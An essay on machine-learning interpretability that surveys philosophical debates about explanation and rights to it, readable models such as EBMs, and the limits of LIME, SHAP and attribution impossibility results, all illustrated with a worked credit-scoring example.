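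Decomposability can also mislead. Lipton warns that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Suppose that 80% of 1,000 old people and 20% of 1,000 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 1% and 2%. Overall, 8.2% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 5.6% of unvaccinated people, because most vaccinated people are old. A linear model that uses only vaccination will therefore add 2.6 percentage points of risk for it, while one that also uses age will subtract 5.5 points.

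Both weights are easy to read, and a feature statement reporting either would be true of its model. But a patient who took the first weight as medical advice would avoid a vaccine that halves her risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

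People have none of the three forms of transparency, so if human decisions are interpretable, it is only through post hoc explanation. Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real basis was race or gender, and a method designed to produce explanations that people like could mislead in the same way on a much larger scale. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to define interpretability first, and anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it.

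### Krishnan's case against the concept

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. If so, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, is a good formal definition of interpretability, because there is no precise meaning to compare it with.

Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" doesn't help much because, as Pedeferri (2021) points out in a summary of Krishnan's paper, it leaves open what a person is supposed to understand. This could be the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Krishnan thinks people often confuse the last two. She compares a causal account of a neural network to a person explaining why she gave an answer by describing how her neurons are firing.

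Her other argument would apply even if the word were clear. People want interpretability for other aims, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. If they describe the problem as a lack of interpretability, they have already chosen one solution and may overlook others. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises her alternatives. For justification, a reliable model is enough, as in the paracetamol example. For discrimination, an auditor can compare outcomes between groups and correct unfair differences with known methods, without an explanation of the model.

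This is persuasive when the aim is something people can measure. If a rule requires a lender to accept men and women at equal rates, counting the acceptances is enough to check compliance. The mortgage example with two towns also supports Krishnan to some extent, because a study of borrowers revealed what loan history indicated, which no description of the model could have done. The hidden penalty for red sports cars is a harder case for her, because it was too small to show up reliably in the outcomes.

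Some interpretability researchers have taken the criticism seriously. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites Krishnan and recommends testing interpretability against other methods in every safety application. It also reports complaints that researchers have left out such comparisons and graded their tools "on their own curve". Shone and Dunlap made a comparison of this kind and found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar shift from searching for the one true algorithm inside a network to judging explanations by how useful they are for a particular goal.

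Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for giving up the concept, but her argument puts the burden on anyone who offers an explanation to say what it is for and why nothing simpler would do.

### Turning one explanation into another

In a paper also called *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling but reply that it is no reason to stop defining interpretability. They blame the confusion on people who treat "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms.

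They start with explanation, which philosophers of science have studied for most of a century, and they argue that four standard accounts of it apply to neural networks:

- A *deductive-nomological* explanation deduces the event from a law and some facts. A steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract such metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
- An *inductive-statistical* explanation cites a statistical law that makes the event more probable, as when a mutation in the BRCA1 gene explains a patient's breast cancer.
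- A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces physical processes and their interactions, as when two opposite sound waves meet and cancel out.
- A *new mechanist* explanation describes parts and their activities, as in the example of the heart.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. The applicant's score of 70 follows from Network A's formula and her two features, and an output of a network with a billion parameters follows in the same way from a far longer formula. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher conclude that complexity never makes a network less explainable, though it can make the explanation harder to understand. Any trade-off would therefore be between accuracy and understanding.

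No applicant could use an explanation with a billion steps, so this may seem to meet the demand for an explanation only technically. They agree that such an explanation may be a bad one, and interpretation is meant to address this. In their view, interpreting an explanation means producing another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations by three pairs of terms, which the loan example can illustrate. The explanation to be interpreted is the deduction of 70 from Network A's formula, 10 + 20M + 10S + 30·ReLU(M + S − 1).

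A total interpretation reworks every part of the explanation, including the premises, the conclusion and the steps between them. An example of a total interpretation is "The lender refuses everyone with both a missed payment and a short history, and she has both, so it refused her." A partial interpretation reworks only some of these parts, perhaps by replacing M with "missed payment" and leaving the arithmetic unchanged.

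The distinction between global and local is the same for interpretations as for feature statements, except that a local interpretation can cover a small range of cases as well as a single output.

An **approximative** interpretation is simpler than the original and only close to it, like the surrogate 2.5 + 35M + 25S. An **isomorphic** one keeps the original's structure. For example, the rule "Start at 10, add 20 for each missed payment, add 10 for a short history, and add 30 for every problem beyond the first" matches Network A's formula term by term. This rule would have stayed true when the lender began counting missed payments, unlike the lender's published statement.

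The weak point is the phrase "easier to understand", which again raises the question of who has to understand and how well. But the account makes that question easier to investigate. Researchers can give similar people two explanations of the same output and see which one they follow better, whereas it is hard to say what would show that a model simply "is interpretable".

### Whether a narrower definition helps

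Defining interpretability as the ability to state which features a model uses, and how it uses them, follows Lipton's advice to fix a meaning for the term. It also answers Pedeferri's question about what a person has to understand, which is those features and their use.

The definition differs from each of Lipton's forms of transparency. Anyone can calculate the weighted sum of five coded features, but it isn't interpretable under the definition because nobody can say in ordinary terms what counts for or against an applicant. Conversely, a network with a million parameters might produce the lender's four scores. Nobody could simulate the network or make sense of its parts, but the table of four scores would still be a complete feature statement for those cases.

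What counts as "terms a person can follow" depends on the person, but this vagueness seems tolerable. Rudin treats interpretability as specific to each field of application, and people manage well enough with the word "legible", which also depends on the reader and is a matter of degree. The word "uses" is a bigger problem, because two people can agree about every output recorded in a lender's files and still disagree about which features the model used.

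The definition addresses the complaint that the word "interpretability" is ambiguous fairly well. It doesn't address Krishnan's argument about aims, because defining a kind of explanation precisely doesn't show that anyone needs it.

### Decisions that need no explanation

By 2019, Microsoft, Google and many other organisations had published principles requiring AI to be "explicable" in some form. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to these principles. For him, an explanation gives the considerations that contributed to a result, so that whoever uses the algorithm can accept, challenge or overrule that result. This is close to a feature statement, though he thinks it should be mainly for the loan officer, not the applicant.

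Robbins argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but is happy with "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. Similarly, he sees no need for an explanation when a bank's fraud detector locks a customer's card until she confirms a purchase. The customer makes the final decision, so all that matters is whether the detector performs well compared with other methods.

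Robbins's most striking example is Cortis, a program that listens to emergency calls for cardiac arrests. It detected them about 30 seconds faster than human operators and was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for the operators. A strict principle of explicability would forbid it. Robbins adds that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the result is the same as if nobody had installed it. That is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to rely on the program might dismiss a caller she would once have taken seriously. Robbins himself says it would be very difficult to establish that an algorithm carries no risk.

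The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns higher-stakes decisions. A loan officer can use an explanation to check a refusal only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But Robbins argues that if she knows this, programmers can write those considerations into ordinary rules, and the lender doesn't need machine learning.

This doesn't follow, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight to give them. A lender might be sure that missed payments and short credit histories are both fair to consider, but not know that they should add 20 and 10 points separately and 60 together. A model can learn these weights in training, and a loan officer can still check that it uses nothing else. People can also recognise a bad consideration, such as the colour of a car, without having a full list of good ones.

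His point about decisions still holds despite this reply, and some defenders of explanation have adopted versions of it. Buijsman thinks what matters is that people can explain the final decision, even if an opaque system helped them make it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, keeps the principle but treats it as a prima facie duty that stronger considerations can override. Cheon thinks the principle supports the autonomy of people who make decisions as well as the trust of those subject to them.

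### Accurate models and worse decisions

Krishnan and Robbins both rely on the idea that an accurate model can be good enough without an explanation. Buijsman challenges this using the critics' own standard, which is results. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision with the model's advice, so the decisions may be much more or less accurate than the model.

He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their answers after seeing those of a model that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without a model (55.5%). When they disagreed with the model, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another study, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an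 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and spent less time on the task.

These studies are good evidence that accuracy is not enough. They are much weaker evidence that explanation is needed, because the comparisons Buijsman reports vary how accurate the advice is or whether people receive it, not whether it comes with an explanation. He accepts that the explanations now available typically fall short of what people would need to rely on a model appropriately. He recommends giving AI roles that don't reduce people to checking its outputs. Krishnan could endorse that, since it is another way to reach the aim without interpreting the model.

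### Is there a right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need explanations to speak up for themselves. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that such a right exists in most cases. They consider three versions. The first is a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. The second is based on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power must be able to justify it to citizens on terms they can all accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that the right, in these versions, is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

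The loan example suggests how such objections can work. If the applicant had a right to see and correct her records, she could discover her old bank's mistake and might not need an explanation of her score. If the lender used a very large network, it might be impossible to get an explanation that was both accurate and short enough to read. If citizens want lending rules that they can all accept, they need a public debate about what lenders may consider, and knowing how the network works would contribute little to that debate. If they suspect that the whole system favours the rich, an audit of who gets loans may test this better than a description of the model.

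Other critics of explanation also prefer alternatives to it. Taylor recommends looking at outcomes, and Babic and colleagues recommend asking whether people can justify the decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust, contestability and planning better than access to the algorithm's inner workings.

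Karlan and Kugelberg also think that defenders of the right unfairly single out automated decisions, since nobody demands as much justification in similar areas of social and scientific policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right.

The argument from rarity is the most doubtful part. Most people who have a right of appeal never need it, but it is still valuable because nobody knows in advance who will. Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 50 of them because of a false record. Telling all 10,000 which features counted against them makes no difference to 9,950. But the other 50 may discover the mistake only because the lender told them a missed payment mattered, and the lender can't write to those 50 alone because it doesn't know who they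 are.

A critic can answer that sending everyone a copy of their records would also work. This is almost the same as sending a feature statement when there are only two features, but with a thousand, the applicant would have to check every entry unless she was told which ones mattered. The case for a right to explanation therefore depends a good deal on how much explanations cost to provide.

Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that requiring explanations can lead to a large loss of accuracy. An explanation that helps people speak up for themselves has to be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They hold that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where decision-makers have to discover the criteria instead of setting them beforehand. An editor choosing novels may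 be an example. Committing herself to criteria that anyone can check will lead her to reject some excellent books. She will choose better if she trusts her judgement, but a rejected novelist will then have no way to verify her explanation.

Cordasco and Véliz find a similar conflict in AI systems. They conclude that requiring full explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so people's interest in speaking up for themselves cannot by itself support a general right to such explanations. They think institutions sometimes owe them anyway, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, also base the right on trust.

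Lending is less open-ended than publishing, because everyone agrees on what repayment is. The lender can use training to find a rule and then describe it, without fixing the criteria first. Buijsman also notes that empirical studies have not found a clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the right answers, so these studies can't show whether such a relation exists for decisions whose criteria are still in dispute.

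### Explanations that create dependence

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that governments must explain their use of algorithms but worries about how the usual explanations affect the people who receive them. A popular kind is the *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have to change for the outcome to be different, as in "With a longer credit history, you would have got the loan." It gives the applicant more power to get what she wants. But it gives her little information about the reasons for the decision or the reliability of the procedure, so she has to accept the decision on authority. Whoever chooses which change to suggest also gains power over her.

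The stakes are clearer in child protection, where agencies already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system listing what parents must do to keep their child, such as arrive on time for appointments, give up alcohol or move house. Few parents would feel free to refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human officials make similar demands, but parents can question them and argue their case in person.

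Pamuk adds that people who comply make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. But borrowers can also make a credit score less accurate, as Lipton points out, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This improves their score by lowering their debt ratio, without making them any more able to repay.

A complete feature statement avoids part of the problem. Pamuk says the choice of counterfactuals need not be troubling if people could have all of them, and the lender's table of four scores provides them all. But for a system with hundreds of inputs, someone would again have to choose what to mention.

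Pamuk also thinks that publishing everything about a system is no solution. Ordinary citizens can't understand the technical details, so power passes to experts, many from private companies, who answer to nobody for how they present those details. Pamuk thinks the public needs *system-level justifications* instead. These would defend how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens, in terms that citizens can understand and by standards that citizens have set through politics.

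One of Pamuk's cases is "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025. The State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revokes visas on that basis. News reports counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk asks whether it would be enough for the department to disclose which phrases its algorithm weighs heavily. Such a list would be a feature statement. Students could protect themselves by avoiding the phrases, but the department would then be shaping what they say. The list also would not show whether the government should be searching their posts at all.

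The list would still be useful to the public that Pamuk wants to empower. If it included ordinary political slogans, that would be strong evidence against any official who defended the policy as a search for supporters of terrorism.

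## Whether a feature statement is true of the model

A list of the phrases that the State Department's algorithm weighs heavily would help students and voters only if the algorithm does weigh them heavily. Likewise, a statement about the refused applicant's missed payment and short credit history would help her only if it were true of the model. One can get such a statement either by using a model simple enough to read or by querying an opaque model many times and trying to infer from its outputs which features it uses.

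### Reading the asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted most accurately. A less accurate method, which learned explicit rules, found the asthma pattern described earlier. Patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

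The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. So they chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, even though it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a type of model whose current version is called an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). It calculates

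risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to the score at each of its values, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map showing what a pair of features adds. A doctor can see the whole pneumonia model by looking at 56 such graphs, one for each feature and ten for pairs.

The asthma graph showed the lower risk immediately. The graphs for chest pain and chronic lung disease also showed lower risks, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate graph revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as 0. Anyone who finds a bad graph can delete or redraw it without retraining the model.

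Being readable did not make the model less accurate. A common measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

The statement "asthma lowers the predicted risk" was true of the model. Whether this behavior was a fault depends on how the model is used. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

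Readable models have limits too. The same paper describes a second model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It matched boosted trees almost exactly, but it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues could show only the six terms that mattered most for each of three patients. The terms shown are exact, but they are a tiny part of the model.

Even a single graph can mislead. In these models, each graph averages zero over the training data. Suppose that 20% of the lender's applicants have a missed payment (M = 1), that 50% have a short history (S = 1), and that the two are independent. Written in this style, the lender's formula becomes

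score = 22 + 35(M − 0.2) + 16(S − 0.5) + 30(M − 0.2)(S − 0.5)

This gives the same four scores as 10 + 20M + 10S + 30MS. But the graph for missed payments now shows a rise of 35 points, which is wrong for every applicant. A missed payment adds 20 points for people with a long history and 50 for people with a short one. To get the correct rise, the reader has to combine the graph with the heat map for the pair.

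### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that people should not use opaque models for such decisions and explain them afterwards. She defines an explanation as a second model meant to reproduce most of what the first one does. If the second model reproduced the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, and otherwise it is wrong about some cases. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a person who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in their own case.

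Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still name the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call a model like ProPublica's a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

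An explanation can also contain too little information to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Both show which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not how it used them.

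The dilemma applies to surrogates, which try to stand in for the whole model, but not to every true statement about a model. If a network with a million parameters only ever produced the lender's four scores, the lender could replace it with a table of four rows, as Rudin recommends. But a statement can be accurate and still incomplete. "A missed payment alone never leads to a refusal" is true of every applicant the lender had in mind, but nobody could run a lending business on that statement alone, so it doesn't replace the model.

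### When simple models are accurate enough

Rudin's advice to use readable models is much easier to follow if they are as accurate as opaque ones. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. For example, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

She also thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more. The heart rates in the pneumonia data are the sort of mistake she has in mind.

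A theory about why simple models do so well comes from the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that where this happens, some of the good models are likely to be simple. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) sets out the steps. When outcomes are noisy, as when one of two borrowers with identical features repays and the other doesn't, complex models tend to learn accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. Within the simpler kind, a larger fraction of the possible models comes close to the best one, and a large set of good models probably contains some that are simpler still.

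The argument depends on noise and on simple functions that can approximate the complex ones. Rudin doesn't apply it to images or language, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

It also doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that approximating a fixed function with a simpler one usually does involve a trade-off. An accurate simple model only has to be somewhere in the large set of good models, whereas an accurate surrogate has to be close to one particular model in that set. So there may be a simple and accurate way to predict which borrowers repay, but no simple and accurate description of the network the lender uses.

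The evidence on accuracy has become less favourable to simple models. The TabArena benchmark compares 99 methods on 51 datasets. It compares them in pairs to produce Elo ratings, as in chess, with a standard random forest fixed at 1000 (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings for October 2026.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
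| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees | 1411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | Many decision trees | 1359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Readable graphs | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

EBM came 58th. On the usual Elo scale, these ratings imply that LightGBM should beat it on about 71% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. In 2025, Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Pretrained neural networks now hold the top places for tabular data, so her claim is no longer true of tabular data in general. It may still be true of the noisiest datasets, which the standings don't list separately.

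However, Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.90, a gap of 20.6% would put the best method at about 0.92. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) found even smaller differences from tree methods. The average AUC on 24 real datasets was 0.909 for LightGBM and 0.908 for both EBM and XGBoost. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression tasks, which involve predicting a number instead of a class. But EBM was almost 300 Elo points behind on TabArena's own regression tasks, so the result depends on the choice of datasets.

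It also depends on what counts as simple. The EBMs that Krishnamoorthy trained on real data averaged 2,278 table cells, compared with 1,674 end points for XGBoost's trees. The cells are much better organised, since each belongs to a graph of one or two features, but nobody could hold them all in mind. Models with only about 130 to 140 rules or terms had an AUC of 0.898 to 0.900, about 0.01 lower than LightGBM. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks such as "repay or default", so a lender would have to try several.

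For many lenders, losing 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC may be reasonable if it gives them a model they can read. Many organisations will still decide against it, and people who want to know which features those organisations' models use will have to work this out from outside.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known methods for this are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Both assign a number to each feature of a single case by querying the model, so they don't need access to its parameters.

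LIME fits a surrogate around one case. For the refused applicant, it would work like this:

1. Make altered copies of her application, for example without the missed payment or with a longer history.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is more like her real application.
4. Find the weighted sum of features that best fits the scores, counting the closest copies most.
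5. Report each feature's weight in that sum.

With two yes-or-no features, there are only four possible applications. Suppose each change halves a copy's weight, so her own application has a weight of 1, each copy with one change has ½, and the copy with both changes has ¼. The best fit then gives 40 points to the missed payment and 30 to the short history. If all four applications have equal weight, the result is 35 and 25, as in the global surrogate from earlier. As the altered copies are given less weight, the result approaches 50 and 40. The lender's model does not determine which weighting is right.

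SHAP estimates Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory as a way to divide what a group earns together among its members. Here the group is the applicant's features, and the amount to divide is the difference between her score and a baseline score. The calculation starts from the baseline, adds her features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

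The answer depends on the baseline. One choice is an applicant with neither problem (M = S = 0). Another is the average applicant in the population, where 20% have a missed payment and 50% have a short history. With this second baseline, the method handles each feature it hasn't yet added by averaging the score over the whole population.

| Features added so far | Score from a clean baseline | Score from the average applicant |
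|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 + 20(0.2) + 10(0.5) + 30(0.2)(0.5) = 22 |
| Missed payment | 30 | 0.5(30) + 0.5(70) = 50 |
| Short history | 20 | 0.8(20) + 0.2(70) = 30 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |

From the clean baseline, the missed payment raises the score by 20 if it is added first (10 to 30) and by 50 if it is added second (20 to 70). Its Shapley value is the average, 35. The short history raises the score by 10 if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its value is 25. The two values sum to 60, the whole difference between 10 and 70.

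Starting from the average applicant, the missed payment adds 28 or 40, which averages to 34. The short history adds 8 or 20, which averages to 14. Together they add 48, the difference between 22 and 70. The short history gets much less than before because half of all applicants have one, so the average score already includes much of its effect.

Shapley's method, by convention, splits the joint 30 points equally between the two features. From the clean baseline, the missed payment gets its separate effect of 20 points plus 15, for a total of 35, and the short history gets its 10 plus 15, for a total of 25.

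Real models have far more features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. Thirty features have over a billion combinations, so SHAP has to estimate the values from a sample. One set of experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 500 sampled combinations and 100 baseline cases for each explanation.

### What the two numbers leave out

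The most useful fact for the refused applicant is that the lender would have accepted her with either problem alone. She can't learn this from either pair of Shapley values, and both are misleading. Once her history reaches three years, her score would be 30 and the lender would accept her. But if she takes the Shapley value for her short history as its effect and subtracts it from her current score of 70, she gets 45 using the value of 25, or 56 using 14. The lender would refuse her at either score, so she would wrongly conclude that there is no point in waiting.

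She couldn't avoid this mistake by studying the numbers more carefully. Consider a different model with no interaction:

score = 10 + 35M + 25S

This model also gives her 70, and her Shapley values from the clean baseline are again 35 and 25. But it gives 45 to someone with only a missed payment, so a longer history would not have helped her. She therefore needs the opposite advice under this model, even though the explanation is the same.

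The calculations so far have produced four answers to what looks like one question.

| Method | Missed payment | Short history | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | 50 | 40 | How far her score would fall if only that feature changed |
| LIME, halving the weight for each change | 40 | 30 | The best weighted sum for applications like hers |
| Shapley values, clean baseline | 35 | 25 | Shares of her difference from an applicant with neither problem |
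| Shapley values, average baseline | 34 | 14 | Shares of her difference from the average applicant |

None of these is a miscalculation, but someone who receives only the numbers doesn't know which question they were computed to answer. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that this is common in practice. In its interviews, 84% of practitioners said they encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to its online study, practitioners either resolved a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve it.

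Some versions of SHAP can even credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the lender's model also receives a feature for being under 25 but does nothing with it, and the applicants under 25 are exactly those with short histories. One version of SHAP fills in the missing features from people who resemble the applicant in the features already added, so once being under 25 is added, it fills in a short history. From the average baseline, the missed payment then gets 36 points, and the short history and being under 25 get 6 each. The 6 points for age correctly measure what someone would learn about her score from her age, but they are false as a statement that the model uses age.

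These mistakes are all accidental, but explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, lists manipulation among the main criticisms of current methods, since someone could design a model so that the usual explanations leave out a feature that affects real decisions. A company's explanation of its own model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use race, even if the method is respected.

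### Impossibility theorems

The example of two models with identical Shapley values is an instance of a general result by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

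Completeness requires a method's numbers to add up to the difference between a model's output and its average output, which is the wrong quantity for many purposes. Suppose that a score depends only on how much an applicant owes. The average score is 30, and someone who owes 5,000 dollars scores 45. The method must give her debt +15, since there is no other feature to share the difference with. Yet at 5,000 dollars the score might be rising, flat or falling as debt increases, so she can't learn from the +15 what would happen if she owed slightly more.

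The main theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near the case, for example whether the score rises or falls with debt. For each behaviour, there is a probability that she recognises it when it is present, measured on the model where she is least likely to do so. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin would also give ½ + ½ = 1.

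This is a worst-case result. It doesn't mean that SHAP is always wrong, and a user who knows more about the model, such as that it is linear, can do better. The result also doesn't strictly cover the lender's model, whose features are yes or no. But Bilodeau and colleagues found similar problems in less extreme conditions. For one family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

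They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and examined 20 cases per network. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably, and no method did well on images. The networks were small, so the results may not carry over to the tree models that are common in lending. But the results do show that the problem described by the theorem occurs in networks people train, not only in artificial examples.

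*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. Suppose that the lender's data include both "missed a payment" and "paid a late fee", which almost always go together. If the lender retrains its network, the old network may rely mainly on the first feature and the new one, though equally accurate, mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a version checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

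A statement about one trained network can still be true, but it may no longer hold after the next retraining, even if the new network is just as accurate and most applicants notice no difference. The same problem affects readable models. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every nearly optimal decision tree for a dataset and compare which features the trees rely on.

### Explanations as idealisations

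Some philosophers think the critics demand too much accuracy. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher argues that these methods are meant to help people understand why a system made a decision, and that a simplified model can do this as an *idealisation* of the original. Idealisations are deliberate falsehoods that make something easier to understand. For example, physics students learn a lot about real slopes by calculating how a ball would move down a slope without friction, although every real slope has some. On Fleisher's view, an explanation can give someone an adequate understanding of a model without having perfect fidelity or even using the same algorithm.

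This is a good reply to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation worthless. The lender's surrogate, 2.5 + 35M + 25S, gives the wrong scores but the right decisions, and it is easier to use than a formula with an interaction. For someone who only wants to predict decisions at the current threshold, the error is as harmless as the missing friction.

However, physicists know that they have left friction out, and they know roughly when it matters. The applicant who receives "35 and 25" doesn't know that the method has divided up an interaction. She needs to know about the interaction, because it is why either problem alone would have been acceptable. Fleisher says that explanations work as idealisations "when things go well", but it is hard to tell when that is. Sullivan, who takes up this problem, agrees that science doesn't require strict fidelity to the truth, but she wants a way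 to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

The false part of an idealisation also probably adds no understanding. The surrogate is useful because it leads people to believe, correctly, that the lender refuses only applicants with both problems, but the lender could tell them that directly. A short true statement is better than a short false one, so idealisation is most useful for models whose behaviour nobody can summarise accurately in a few sentences.

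### How to test a feature statement

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual predictive behaviour. People can therefore test whether an explanation is faithful even without seeing the model's parameters.

One way to test a feature statement is to give it to people, ask them to predict the model's outputs for new cases, and count how often they are right. The result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Someone who believed that the lender used 10 + 35M + 25S would be right about every applicant with both problems or neither. An applicant with only a missed payment would reveal her mistake, because the model gives 30 where she expects 45. Testers should therefore look for cases in which rival statements imply different outputs, including cases that are rare in the organisation's files.

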